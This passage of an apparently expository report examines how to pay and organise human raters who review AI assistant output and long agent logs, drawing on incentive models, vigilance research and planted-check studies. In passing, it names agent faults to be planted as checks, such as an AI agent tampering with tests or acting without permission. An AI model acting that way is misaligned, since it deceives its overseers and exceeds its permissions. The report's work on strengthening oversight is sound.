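An employer could also pay raters for deciding without the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with 180 people recruited through Prolific. They started from a simple model in which a person can accept an AI's answer or make the effort to solve the task. A rational person accepts if

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

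Here *P* is the chance of being right, *λ* is the cost of effort, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the effort costs the equivalent of 1 penny, a correct answer earns 6 pence and there is no penalty. Someone who would be right 80% of the time should then accept any suggestion that is at least 63% likely to be right. They rely too much on the AI because the extra pay they could expect from working out the answer themselves doesn't cover the effort. A bonus of *λ*/*P*(human), here 1.25 pence, for each correct independent answer removes this bias.

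In the experiment, each participant had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph appeared with the AI's suggestion and its confidence. Participants could accept the suggestion or choose an answer themselves on a second screen, which no longer showed the suggestion. The researchers assigned 60 people to each of three pay plans, all with a maximum performance payment of £1.80. The targeted plan offered a bonus only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

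| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for solving correctly | None | 3p on every photograph | 6p on low-confidence photographs |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI suggestions accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| "Solved", but with the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

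The researchers had chosen ten photographs on which people and the AI performed similarly, ten on which the AI did better and ten on which people did better. The averages for each type were:

| Type of photograph | Measure | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar performance | Accuracy | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| | Suggestions accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| AI does better | Accuracy | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
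| | Suggestions accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| People do better | Accuracy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| | Suggestions accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

(The averages give more weight to participants whose results the researchers could measure more precisely, so the overall acceptance rates are not simple averages of the three types.)

The fixed bonus greatly reduced the number of suggestions people accepted but did not make people more accurate. Many clicked to solve the photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer, because a correct answer earned the bonus even if it matched the suggestion. Some of these matches were probably honest agreement, since people who solve more photographs themselves will agree with the AI more often. But participants also said they did this for the money. One wrote that even when the AI was right, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order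 to receive the bonus."

The targeted bonus looks better, especially on the photographs where people outperformed the AI. Under it, participants accepted 10.1% of suggestions when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it was not, so they responded to the targeting. They also reported a greater mental load, and Holstein and colleagues estimate that this accounted for about a quarter of the drop in photographs finished.

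The evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. Accuracy rose by one percentage point overall, or 0.09 standard deviations, and by 0.25 standard deviations on photographs where people did better. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison of the participants would probably not distinguish either gain from chance. The changes in accepting and copying suggestions were much larger, more than one standard deviation in most comparisons, and are easier to trust.

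The task was also different from reviewing long records. It lasted five minutes, the bonuses were worth pennies, and AI mistakes were common, so the experiment did not test whether people stay careful when an assistant is almost always right. But copying would probably be at least as tempting in a three-hour review. A company that pays raters for ticking "I reviewed this independently" should expect more of them to tick it, whether or not they did. A bonus for catching planted faults avoids this problem because a rater who copies the assistant gets the planted record wrong.

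### Giving the assistant predictable weak spots

The targeted bonus depended on knowing where the AI was likely to fail. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative gives similar advice based on Bastani and Cachon's work. It recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over uniformly reliable AI, because people can then concentrate on the weak areas.

Suppose the invented company's assistant marks a quarter of records as uncertain, and 80% of the faults it misses are in that quarter. The company asks raters to review those records carefully and look quickly at the rest. Each rater does 120 careful reviews a year instead of 480, which frees 900 hours. If the company plants faults in 5% of the uncertain records, the $5,000 bonuses cost $21,000 per rater instead of $84,000. Raters catch 58% of the faults the assistant misses, compared with 70% if they review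 everything carefully. Across the company, they catch about 45 faults instead of 54.

This trade-off is worthwhile unless the extra nine faults are very costly, but it depends on the assistant's confidence being accurate. If its missed faults were spread evenly, the raters would catch only 25% of them. Holstein and colleagues advise employers to check that a system's stated confidence matches its real accuracy before basing bonuses on it. The company should also keep carefully reviewing some of the records that the assistant marks as safe, or it would not notice if an update gave the assistant a new weakness there.

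### Asking for a verdict before showing the advice

The company could also hide the assistant's flags until the rater has submitted a first verdict, then show the flags and let the rater revise the verdict. In the example, this catches 97% of faults, the same share as when a careful rater sees the flags from the start, but it lets the company measure and pay for the first verdict separately.

Before raters see the assistant's flags, their care affects the verdict on all 4% of records that contain a serious fault, not only the 0.4% with a fault that the assistant missed. A bonus for a correct first verdict would therefore have to be $6,250 instead of $62,500. That is still far too high, but first verdicts also make checks easier to find, because any record with a known fault can serve as a check, even if the assistant catches the fault.

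The assistant's correct flags can also serve as checks on raters. In a year, each rater reviews about 17 records with a real fault that the assistant later flags. A careful rater would report 12 of these faults in the first verdict, and a skimmer would report fewer than two. This is almost as much evidence as the 24 planted checks considered earlier would give. However, the company would first have to confirm that the flags were right and, as with planted checks, ask raters where each fault was.

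A first verdict may also help people keep their skills. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula, credited to Singh and others, for the share of cases that people must work on without decisive machine input to stop their ability declining:

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*)

Here *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn from handling its failures, and *γ* is how fast their skill fades when they rely on the AI. If *φ* is ten times *γ*, people must do half the cases themselves when the AI fails on one in ten, and 91% when it fails on one in a hundred. For radiologists, the paper puts the share above 90%. Planted faults could give raters more practice, as long as the company tells them what they missed. However, the formula comes from a theoretical model, and its simplest version assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer.

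There is little direct evidence on whether raters should give a first verdict before seeing the AI's advice. Holstein's participants saw the photograph and the suggestion together, so the study didn't test whether a first verdict would have helped. The paper cites a study of essay writing in which people who used AI immediately showed less brain activity than people who first worked alone, but that is weak evidence about the accuracy of ratings. Delaying the advice prevents raters from using it to save time in a long log, and it does nothing if they secretly ask another model. A company could start by hiding the flags on a random sample of records and comparing the results.

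### Permitting, logging or banning private AI use

Estimates of undisclosed AI use are mostly a year or more old, and they cover written answers rather than reviews of long records. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and others that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. For 2025, it cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang in the previous section) that 34% of Prolific participants reported using the models for open-ended questions. Self-reports may miss people who do not want to admit using them.

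Their own survey, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, asked researchers instead of workers. Of 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 said they had seen AI use in their data. One suspicious answer is enough for a researcher to say yes, and others may have missed AI use, so this figure doesn't measure the share of workers who use AI. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen it. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

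Researchers who noticed AI use mainly relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers, each cited by 64% of them. Only 11% used detection software. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably distinguish human answers from AI-assisted ones in this kind of work. Speed is a weak clue when records are long, because a rater can wait three hours before submitting a copied verdict.

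A ban is therefore hard to enforce. Among researchers who had expected AI use and taken precautions, 68% used warnings and 32% disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues note that warnings may give workers the idea of using AI, and that people can get around technical obstacles if the time saved is worth the trouble. Time-tracking software like Mercor's can miss AI use on a second computer. An unenforced ban gives an advantage to raters who ignore it. A ban makes most sense when the company needs an independent human opinion and can have raters work on a controlled computer.

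If a rater's private model catches half of the planted faults, careful reading adds only half as much to the rater's chance of earning each bonus. The bonus needed to stop raters from copying that model therefore doubles, from about $5,143 to $10,286. As private models improve, the required bonus rises further, and incentive collapse returns even though the company controls its own assistant. The company should test its planted faults on the models that raters can easily buy. If one of those models regularly finds faults that the official assistant misses, the company should run it too and plant faults that both miss.

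For most fault-finding, the best policy is to provide a good assistant, log what it shows each rater, and allow other tools if the rater reports their use. The log lets the company separate what a rater added from what the assistant supplied, and identify false agreement in peer scoring. The company still needs planted faults because the log cannot reveal all undisclosed tool use. Raters should not lose money for disclosing a tool. One in five of the researchers who noticed AI use learned of it because workers volunteered it, which workers would be unlikely to do if it meant losing pay.

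### Who checks the AI, and who takes the job

A bonus that works for one rater may fail for another with only slightly less skill. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. Delegating without checking is worthwhile if the effort saved outweighs the loss in accuracy. The benefit of checking is proportional to the chance that the AI is wrong, so it shrinks as the AI improves.

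In Huang and colleagues' main model, a small difference in checking ability can abruptly change how a worker works, so two raters with similar test scores may behave very differently with the same assistant. The change is abrupt partly because the model assumes that the cost and benefit of delegation rise linearly, which makes it best to delegate everything or nothing. Adding a cost that rises faster as people delegate more leads some workers to delegate only part of the time and makes the change smoother.

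Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with one clinician who read 38 patient cases. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 17 cases when working alone, the AI in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15, while taking about a third less time. According to the model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. Differences of two or three cases are too small to prove anything, and the example is presented as a way to estimate the model's quantities, not as a test of the model. But it shows how someone can save time with an assistant and do slightly worse work.

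Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check and reduces the losses from careless delegation. Their model assumes that the employer can observe this effort, but with long records the employer may see only which files a rater opened and for how long. The fixed bonus in Holstein's experiment shows how easily people can produce visible signs of effort without doing the work. Rewards for logged activity therefore need to be small, with most of the bonus tied to finding planted faults.

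The assistant can also change who applies. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models academic reviewers who differ in conscientiousness and benefit somewhat from appearing to do a good review. They can decline an invitation, accept it and read the paper, or accept it and submit an AI-written report. Careless people decline when AI reports are unconvincing, because accepting isn't worth the trouble. Once the reports are good enough, they accept too.

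Suppose accepting an invitation takes a reviewer 3 units of effort, and a convincing report brings a benefit of 10 units. Reading the paper takes between 0 and 10 units of effort, spread evenly across reviewers. If AI reports bring less than 30% of the full benefit, only the 70% of reviewers who need less than 7 units to read the paper accept, and they all read it. At 30%, everyone else also finds it worthwhile to accept and copy an AI report, so the share of accepted reviews that involve reading suddenly drops from 100% to 70%. An employer that counts only willing reviewers would think its recruitment had improved. At 60%, the share that involve reading falls to 40%, because some people who used to read now prefer to copy.

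Detection can discourage careless reviewers from accepting if they know about it in advance. In this example, with AI reports worth 60% of the full benefit, copying stops being worthwhile when the journal catches more than half of the copied reports, or more than a third if it also imposes a penalty of 3. Hakobyan's main analysis leaves out this effect and treats detection as removing bad reports after reviewers have chosen how to work.

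Paid rating work has a similar problem, and the steady wage makes it worse. Without time tracking, a rater in our example who copies every flag collects $9,600 a month for about 40 hours of meetings and write-ups. The $5,000 planted-fault bonus roughly cancels the gain from skimming for someone whose time is worth $60 an hour. For someone who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere, skimming saves time worth $250 a record, and the bonus would have to be $8,333 to cancel that gain. The job will therefore attract people who already have other work and plan to copy, and some may later show employers the copied verdicts as proof of their own skill. The company can discourage them by testing applicants without an assistant, starting them on short contracts and renewing only if they catch enough planted faults.

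## Keeping attention steady when faults are rare

A bonus for finding planted faults gives raters a reason to read each record, but a motivated rater can still look straight at a fault and miss it. Some raters miss faults because they don't want to read the whole log, and skim it to save two and a half hours. Others spend the full three hours on it, but by the end they no longer notice the important line. Pay mainly affects how willing raters are to look. To help them stay attentive, an employer has to change how often faults turn up and how it arranges the work.

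### Why motivated people miss things

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British Air Force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. He had people watch a clock hand for more than two hours and report rare irregularities in its movement. They detected fewer as time went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes.

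Researchers still disagree about how alertness affects detection, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a review of the first 75 years of work. One difficulty, described in *Beyond detection rate*, is that detections can fall either because people notice less or because they become more reluctant to report what they notice. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in these vigilance experiments were fleeting, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Mackworth's result is therefore a better guide to approving an agent's actions as they happen than to reading a finished log, where the rater can scroll back.

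People miss rare targets more often even when the targets stay in view. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that nothing was there when tools were rare. Part of this may be habit, since someone who has pressed the "nothing there" key a hundred times may press it again too fast. Letting people correct their last answer removed the effect of rarity in some laboratory tasks, but not in experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage.

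Professionals can also miss more faults when faults are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

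| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal clinical work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Test session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the test session, all six readers found seven of those cancers, and at least one found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was, but Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the gap, because the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

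Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty cases from sound ones (sensitivity, *d*′) from how much evidence they demand before reporting a fault (the criterion, *c*):

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of faults found, *F* is the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. *d*′ is 1.37 and *c* is 0.16 for the clinic, compared with 1.79 and −0.28 for the test session. The radiologists demanded more evidence before flagging a case in the clinic and may also have been worse at telling diseased cases from healthy ones, though 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

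When targets are rare, people mainly become stricter about reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the criterion for reporting a target was, on average, 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare. It found no reliable change in sensitivity and no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

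Rewards can shift the criterion somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards than when they carried equal ones. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. None of these studies of professionals varied pay, so they cannot show how much of the radiologists' gap a bonus would have closed.

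The invented company could copy the design of Evans and colleagues to find out why its raters miss faults. It would pay them to review a test set in which half of the records contain a fault, then compare their results with how often they catch similar planted faults in ordinary work. A rater who does badly on both needs training or different work. One who does well on the test but badly at work may be skimming, or may have stopped expecting to find faults. The log of which files the rater opened, and for how long, can help the company tell which.

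### What airports gain by inserting false threats

Airport screening has the same problem, and many airports respond with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats. A screener who spots the image learns at once that it was artificial. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, add that screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

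They cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But performance data are secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much detection improved or how many needless bag searches the system caused.

Becker and colleagues' own experiments are easier to interpret. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, which raised the share with a T to 25%. They circled the T in each extra display in red after the student answered. Students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and their false alarm rate stayed below 2.2%.

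The benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. When people searched for either a T or an O and all the planted targets were one letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar-looking items but did not lead them to examine more items before giving up.

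How often each kind of target appears seems to affect detection of that kind separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs in which game players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* likewise reports that people missed the rarer type of target more often when the overall target rate stayed the same, and concludes that adding unimportant targets is a poor remedy.

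### Applying this to long records

In the running example, planting faults in 5% of records raises the share with a fault from 4% to about 9%. This change is probably too small to affect raters' expectations much. In Caruso and colleagues' data, the criterion shifted by 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in target frequency. Five points would therefore shift it by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small part of the 1.8 standard deviation difference between rare and common targets.

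Planting faults has a larger effect when raters have an assistant. They then mainly look for faults the assistant has not flagged, and planting raises the share of records with an unflagged fault from 0.4% to 5.4%. But if the company divides the planted faults among eight types, each rater sees only three of each type in a year. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples from one category, such as weapons, might help people find everything in that category, but did not test this. The company could try planting varied faults from broad categories, such as tampering with tests or acting without permission.

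We don't know how far any of these results apply to a three-hour review. The target in a search display has a recognisable shape, but whether a step in a log is faulty may depend on what the agent was supposed to do. Faults could also be sparser in long logs. If each log has 200 steps and one log in 25 contains a single faulty step, the rater reads 5,000 steps for every faulty one.

A second reader is an alternative to planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. In the example, a second careful reader working independently would raise the share of faults found from 70% to 91%. The second reading costs $180 a record and finds one more fault in every 119 records, so each additional fault costs about $21,400 to find, more than three times the cost per fault of the initial review. A second reading makes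 sense only for records where a missed fault would be very costly.

A cheaper change is to ask every rater to name the most suspicious step in the log before giving a verdict. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and others that eliminated the rare-target effect by asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. When Gillies and Kosovicheva then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect returned. A company could have someone else, such as a senior rater, decide whether the named step is a fault. Checking one step might take only ten minutes, though faults that involve several steps would take longer.

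### Choosing what feedback to give, and when

Feedback after every item can make rare faults harder to catch. Caruso and colleagues found that it increased the shift in people's criterion by almost one standard deviation. Most of the messages confirm that there was no fault, which strengthens raters' expectation that they will never find one. If the company could confirm all 40 of a rater's monthly verdicts, about 38 of the messages would concern sound records. Summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from a single publication.

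Feedback works better when it concentrates on items that contain a target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tested, including working in pairs and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but the letters in their search task were easy to tell apart.

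In their last experiment, they also tested whether planted targets need feedback. Of the plants, 80% were one letter and 20% were the other. Across the feedback and no-feedback groups combined, detection of the more commonly planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter improved only in the group that received feedback. People miss about 30% of plants, and without feedback they never learn that those targets were there. Overall, the group with feedback found 75.1% of targets and the group without it found 68.0%. But this gap was not reliably smaller in the block without plants, so the groups may have differed for other reasons.

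Researchers have also improved detection by lying to participants. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who received false or exaggerated reports of how much they had missed became readier to report a target, though in a mammography task they reported targets too readily. An employer that did this would also give raters good reason to distrust every later result, including those that decide their pay.

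The timing involves a conflict. Prompt feedback reaches raters while they still remember the log, but releasing results every three months protects the checks. The company could keep to that schedule for checks that count towards the bonus, and give each rater one practice record a month with immediate feedback and no effect on pay. At three hours each, the practice records would cost $86,400 a year in wages. (There can be separate reasons to withhold evaluations when a job lasts many months.)

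The explanation a rater needs after missing a fault depends on why they missed it. Becker and colleagues distinguished targets that people never looked at from targets they looked at but didn't recognise. In the eye-tracking experiment, planting reduced the share of targets missed because people never looked at them from 17.8% to 12.5%, but had no clear effect on failures to recognise. A rater who never opened the file with the fault mainly needs to know that it was there, while one who spent ten minutes in that file needs to know why the passage was wrong. Showing the second rater the fault alongside a similar-looking harmless case may help.

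These experiments do not compare a score with a rank or a discussion. A score is useful if raters also see how uncertain it is. A rank would mostly reward luck, because even if all 40 raters were equally careful, the best and worst would typically differ by nine or ten catches out of 24 after a year. Discussing a missed fault with a senior rater takes more time, but it lets the person who missed it explain how they read the passage, and it may reveal a problem with the answer key or the instructions.

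### How feedback can teach raters to spot the checks

Each time raters are told that an item was a check, they also learn what checks look like. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that artefacts and implausible scenes sometimes make projected threats look unrealistic. A screener who learns to recognise those artefacts can score well without getting better at finding real guns. Raters could similarly learn that edited logs have oddly regular timestamps. The eye-tracking results suggest that raters could do this without intending to cheat, because attention moves towards whatever the planted items have in common.

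The company can reduce this problem by sending feedback on confirmed natural faults in the same format, so that a message about a missed fault does not always mean the fault was planted. The messages should explain the agent's mistake but not how the company made the check. Appeals will still reveal some planted faults, so the company also needs to vary how it plants them and keep some types out of the feedback. If raters catch 85% of the familiar planted faults but only 55% of equally difficult ones made by a new method, they have probably learned to recognize the familiar method.

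### Limiting sessions and workload

The best recent evidence on workload comes from software engineers who review AI-assisted pull requests (proposed changes to a program). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull request volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

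| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval does not prove that the reviewer skimmed, since good code may need no comment. The company also did not reverse a larger share of changes, though He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects. They studied one firm, where the reviewers were coworkers who also had their own code to write. Still, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew only about 1.7 times while total volume more than tripled.

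Surveys of developers have found similar results. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported more pull requests to review, and 25.9% called low-effort AI-generated submissions from newcomers a major problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the extra volume to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Developers said AI review tools helped with quality and speed, but those who used them did not report less difficulty keeping up.

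Suppose the company in the example raises the cap, doubling each rater's load from 40 to 80 records a month, but leaves the 120 review hours unchanged. Each rater would then have time for 32 careful reviews and 48 skims. Across the company, raters would catch about 522 serious faults a year instead of 538, and miss 1,014 instead of 230.

These studies measure workload rather than session length, so the company would have to find a good length itself. Each rater already has 40 hours a month of meetings and write-ups, and the company could schedule about an hour of this work after every three hours of review at no extra cost. A paid fifteen-minute break during each review would cost $15 a record. For raters working without an assistant, the break would be as cost-effective as careful review itself if it raised the share of faults caught from 70% to about 76%.

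Becker and colleagues suggest that planted targets could show when a searcher needs a break. Each rater sees only two planted faults a month, too few to show this for any one rater, but the 40 raters together see 960 a year. The company could randomly assign half of the reviews to a single three-hour sitting and half to two shorter sittings on the same day. A fall in the catch rate from 70% to 61% would probably show up within the year.

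When more records arrive than raters can read carefully, the company should keep the cap and choose which records to leave unread. He and colleagues similarly advise firms to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to set targets for how thoroughly changes are reviewed as well as how many. The company should mark the unread records as unreviewed, so that nobody later mistakes a hurried approval for evidence that the work was sound.

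## Paying over months when errors surface late

A program that a rater approved in January may fail in April. By then the company has paid for the review and usually cannot get the money back. It can hold back part of the pay until there is more evidence, or offer a job that the rater would be sorry to lose. Both methods need time to work and depend on the rater believing that the company will keep its word.

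### Making the job worth keeping

In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) argue that the threat of dismissal discourages shirking only if the job is better than the worker's next best option. A worker who could immediately find an equally good job would lose nothing by being fired.

Without time tracking, a rater in the running example who skims every record saves $6,000 worth of time a month. Suppose skimming raises the monthly chance of dismissal from 2% to 30%. The rater then gains by working carefully only if the job is worth at least $21,400 more to them than their next best option ($6,000 divided by 0.28).

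The company could provide this through a higher wage, but the premium depends on how much longer the job will last. If we ignore discounting and the small risk that a careful rater is dismissed, the premium is about $2,140 a month with ten months left and $10,700 a month with two left. In the last month, no wage premium works, because the rater has no future pay to lose.

Shapiro and Stiglitz's model has no fixed last month. Instead, the job may end at any time for reasons unrelated to the worker, at a rate *b*. If *e* is the gain from shirking, *q* the rate at which the employer catches shirkers and *r* the interest rate, the premium must be at least

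(*r* + *b*) × *e*/*q*

A worker who will probably leave soon therefore needs a larger premium. Ignoring interest, a project that lasts ten months on average requires the same premium as a contract with ten months left, $2,140 a month, but the project's premium stays constant as time passes. If raters expect projects to last only two weeks, as the television worker's did, the premium rises to almost $43,000 a month. No employer would pay that, so short and unpredictable projects have to rely on other controls.

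Time tracking cuts the gain from skimming to $1,000 a month, which reduces all these figures to one-sixth of their previous size. A job with ten months left would then need a premium of about $360 a month.

### What a completion bonus changes

Lazear (1979) argued that employers can discourage shirking with pay that rises over a career, even if the worker's output does not. A worker who accepted low pay early on has more to lose later if caught shirking. Hutchens (1987) infers from this that delayed pay should be less common in jobs where effort is easy to monitor.

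Delaying pay does not by itself motivate new workers, as Akerlof and Katz (1989) show in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*. They compare delayed pay to a trust fund that the worker forfeits if caught shirking. If the company held back a quarter of the $9,600 monthly wage, the fund would take nine months to reach $21,400, and until then raters would still gain by skimming. An upfront deposit would solve this, but employers rarely ask for one.

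Akerlof and Katz find that the cheapest solution in their basic model is to add a premium to the normal wage and pay it all at the end, so that the worker has the whole premium at stake throughout the job. In a twelve-month contract, a flat premium of $10,700 a month would keep raters careful only through the tenth month and would cost about $129,000 per rater. A completion bonus of $26,800 would keep them careful for all twelve months. It has to exceed $21,400 because even a careful rater has a 2% chance of being dismissed each month and may never collect it. With time tracking, the bonus falls to about $4,500, or 4% of the annual wage. The company should pay it only after scoring the last month's checks, because otherwise raters could still skim in that month.

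This plan can fail if the project is cancelled. If the project has a 10% chance of ending each month and raters lose the bonus when it does, the bonus must rise from $26,800 to about $85,000. The contract should therefore promise the full bonus to everyone in good standing if the company ends the project early. With time tracking, this would cost the company at most about $180,000 for 40 raters.

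A company unwilling to take that risk could let the bonus build up gradually and check new raters more closely in the meantime. Akerlof and Katz suggest giving recent hires work that is easier to monitor, which for raters could mean more planted faults in the first few months. Early carelessness matters less if new workers produce little anyway, but more if they learn only by doing the job properly. Reviewing long records is probably closer to the second case.

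### Renewing three-month contracts

The assumed monthly dismissal rates of 2% for careful raters and 30% for skimmers are hard to achieve with two planted faults a month. A skimmer is nine times as likely as a careful rater to miss both faults, but the assumed rates differ by a factor of fifteen. A three-month contract gives the company six results before it decides whether to renew.

The table shows three possible renewal rules. A rater who skims for one of the three months catches 10% of that month's faults and 70% of the faults in the other two.

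| Catches needed for renewal | Careful raters who lose renewal | One-month skimmers who lose renewal | Value of renewal needed to prevent a month of skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 1.1% | 6.9% | $102,900 |
| 3 of 6 | 7.0% | 29.7% | $26,500 |
| 4 of 6 | 25.6% | 67.9% | $14,200 |

The most lenient rule removes most people who skim throughout, but is unlikely to remove someone who skims for only one month. The strictest rule removes a quarter of the careful raters every three months. Requiring three catches is a reasonable compromise, and the company can use time tracking to lower the required value of renewal to $4,400.

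Offers of renewal, like wage premiums, weaken as incentives near the end of a project. If raters know the project will stop in December, an offer to renew in January can't motivate them, so the last contract needs a completion bonus.

### How long to hold back pay

A completion bonus is paid when the job ends, whether or not there is enough evidence to judge the work. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) examines when to pay for work whose effects appear gradually. Waiting gives the employer better evidence, but a worker who needs the money sooner will want higher pay in return for the delay.

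The 2019 working paper version gives a simple rule for a worker who does not mind risk and cannot be fined. The employer pays only if the results are those that most strongly suggest careful work. When the worker's other options are poor, the best time to pay is the *t* that maximises

exp(−Δ*r* · *t*) × *I*(*t*)

Δ*r* is how much faster the worker discounts the future than the employer does. *I*(*t*) is one minus the ratio of the chance of those results after careless work to their chance after careful work. *I*(*t*) never falls, because the employer can always ignore later evidence. If it grows smoothly, the employer should wait to pay until its percentage growth rate has dropped to Δ*r*.

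Suppose the company offers a separate bonus for each month's 40 reviews and pays it if no missed fault from that month has surfaced. A careful rater misses 0.48 serious faults a month on average, and a skimmer misses 1.44. Half of the missed faults surface within three months, half of the remainder in the next three, and so on. The last two columns show what the company would pay a careful rater on average for each month's work, depending on how much the rater minds waiting.

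| Wait | Missed faults that have surfaced | Waiting costs the rater 2% a month | Waiting costs the rater 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 21% | $34,100 | $35,100 |
| 3 months | 50% | $16,700 | $18,300 |
| 6 months | 75% | $13,200 | $15,800 |
| 9 months | 88% | $12,600 | $16,600 |
| 12 months | 94% | $12,900 | $18,400 |

The best time to wait before paying the bonus is about nine months for a rater with some savings and six for one who needs the money sooner. Even with these waits, the bonus is larger than the monthly wage unless the company also tracks time, which reduces the bonus to between $2,100 and $2,600. Missed faults that surface later are weak evidence of carelessness, since serious faults are rare and careful raters miss some too. Basing delayed pay on planted faults usually costs the company less.

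If raters have good alternatives, the company has to pay them well anyway, so it can make some of that pay conditional instead of adding a bonus. This shortens the best wait. With time tracking, the company could in theory put a whole month's pay at risk for about sixteen days. But a careful rater would lose a month's pay through bad luck about once every 19 months, which few people would accept.

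For workers who dislike risk, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend spreading payments over more dates and levels of performance, and requiring better performance to earn the same payment at a later date. They compare this with private equity, where fund managers' profit shares usually depend on a target that rises over time. The company could pay part of a bonus after three months and part after nine, and reduce each payment for confirmed missed faults without cancelling it.

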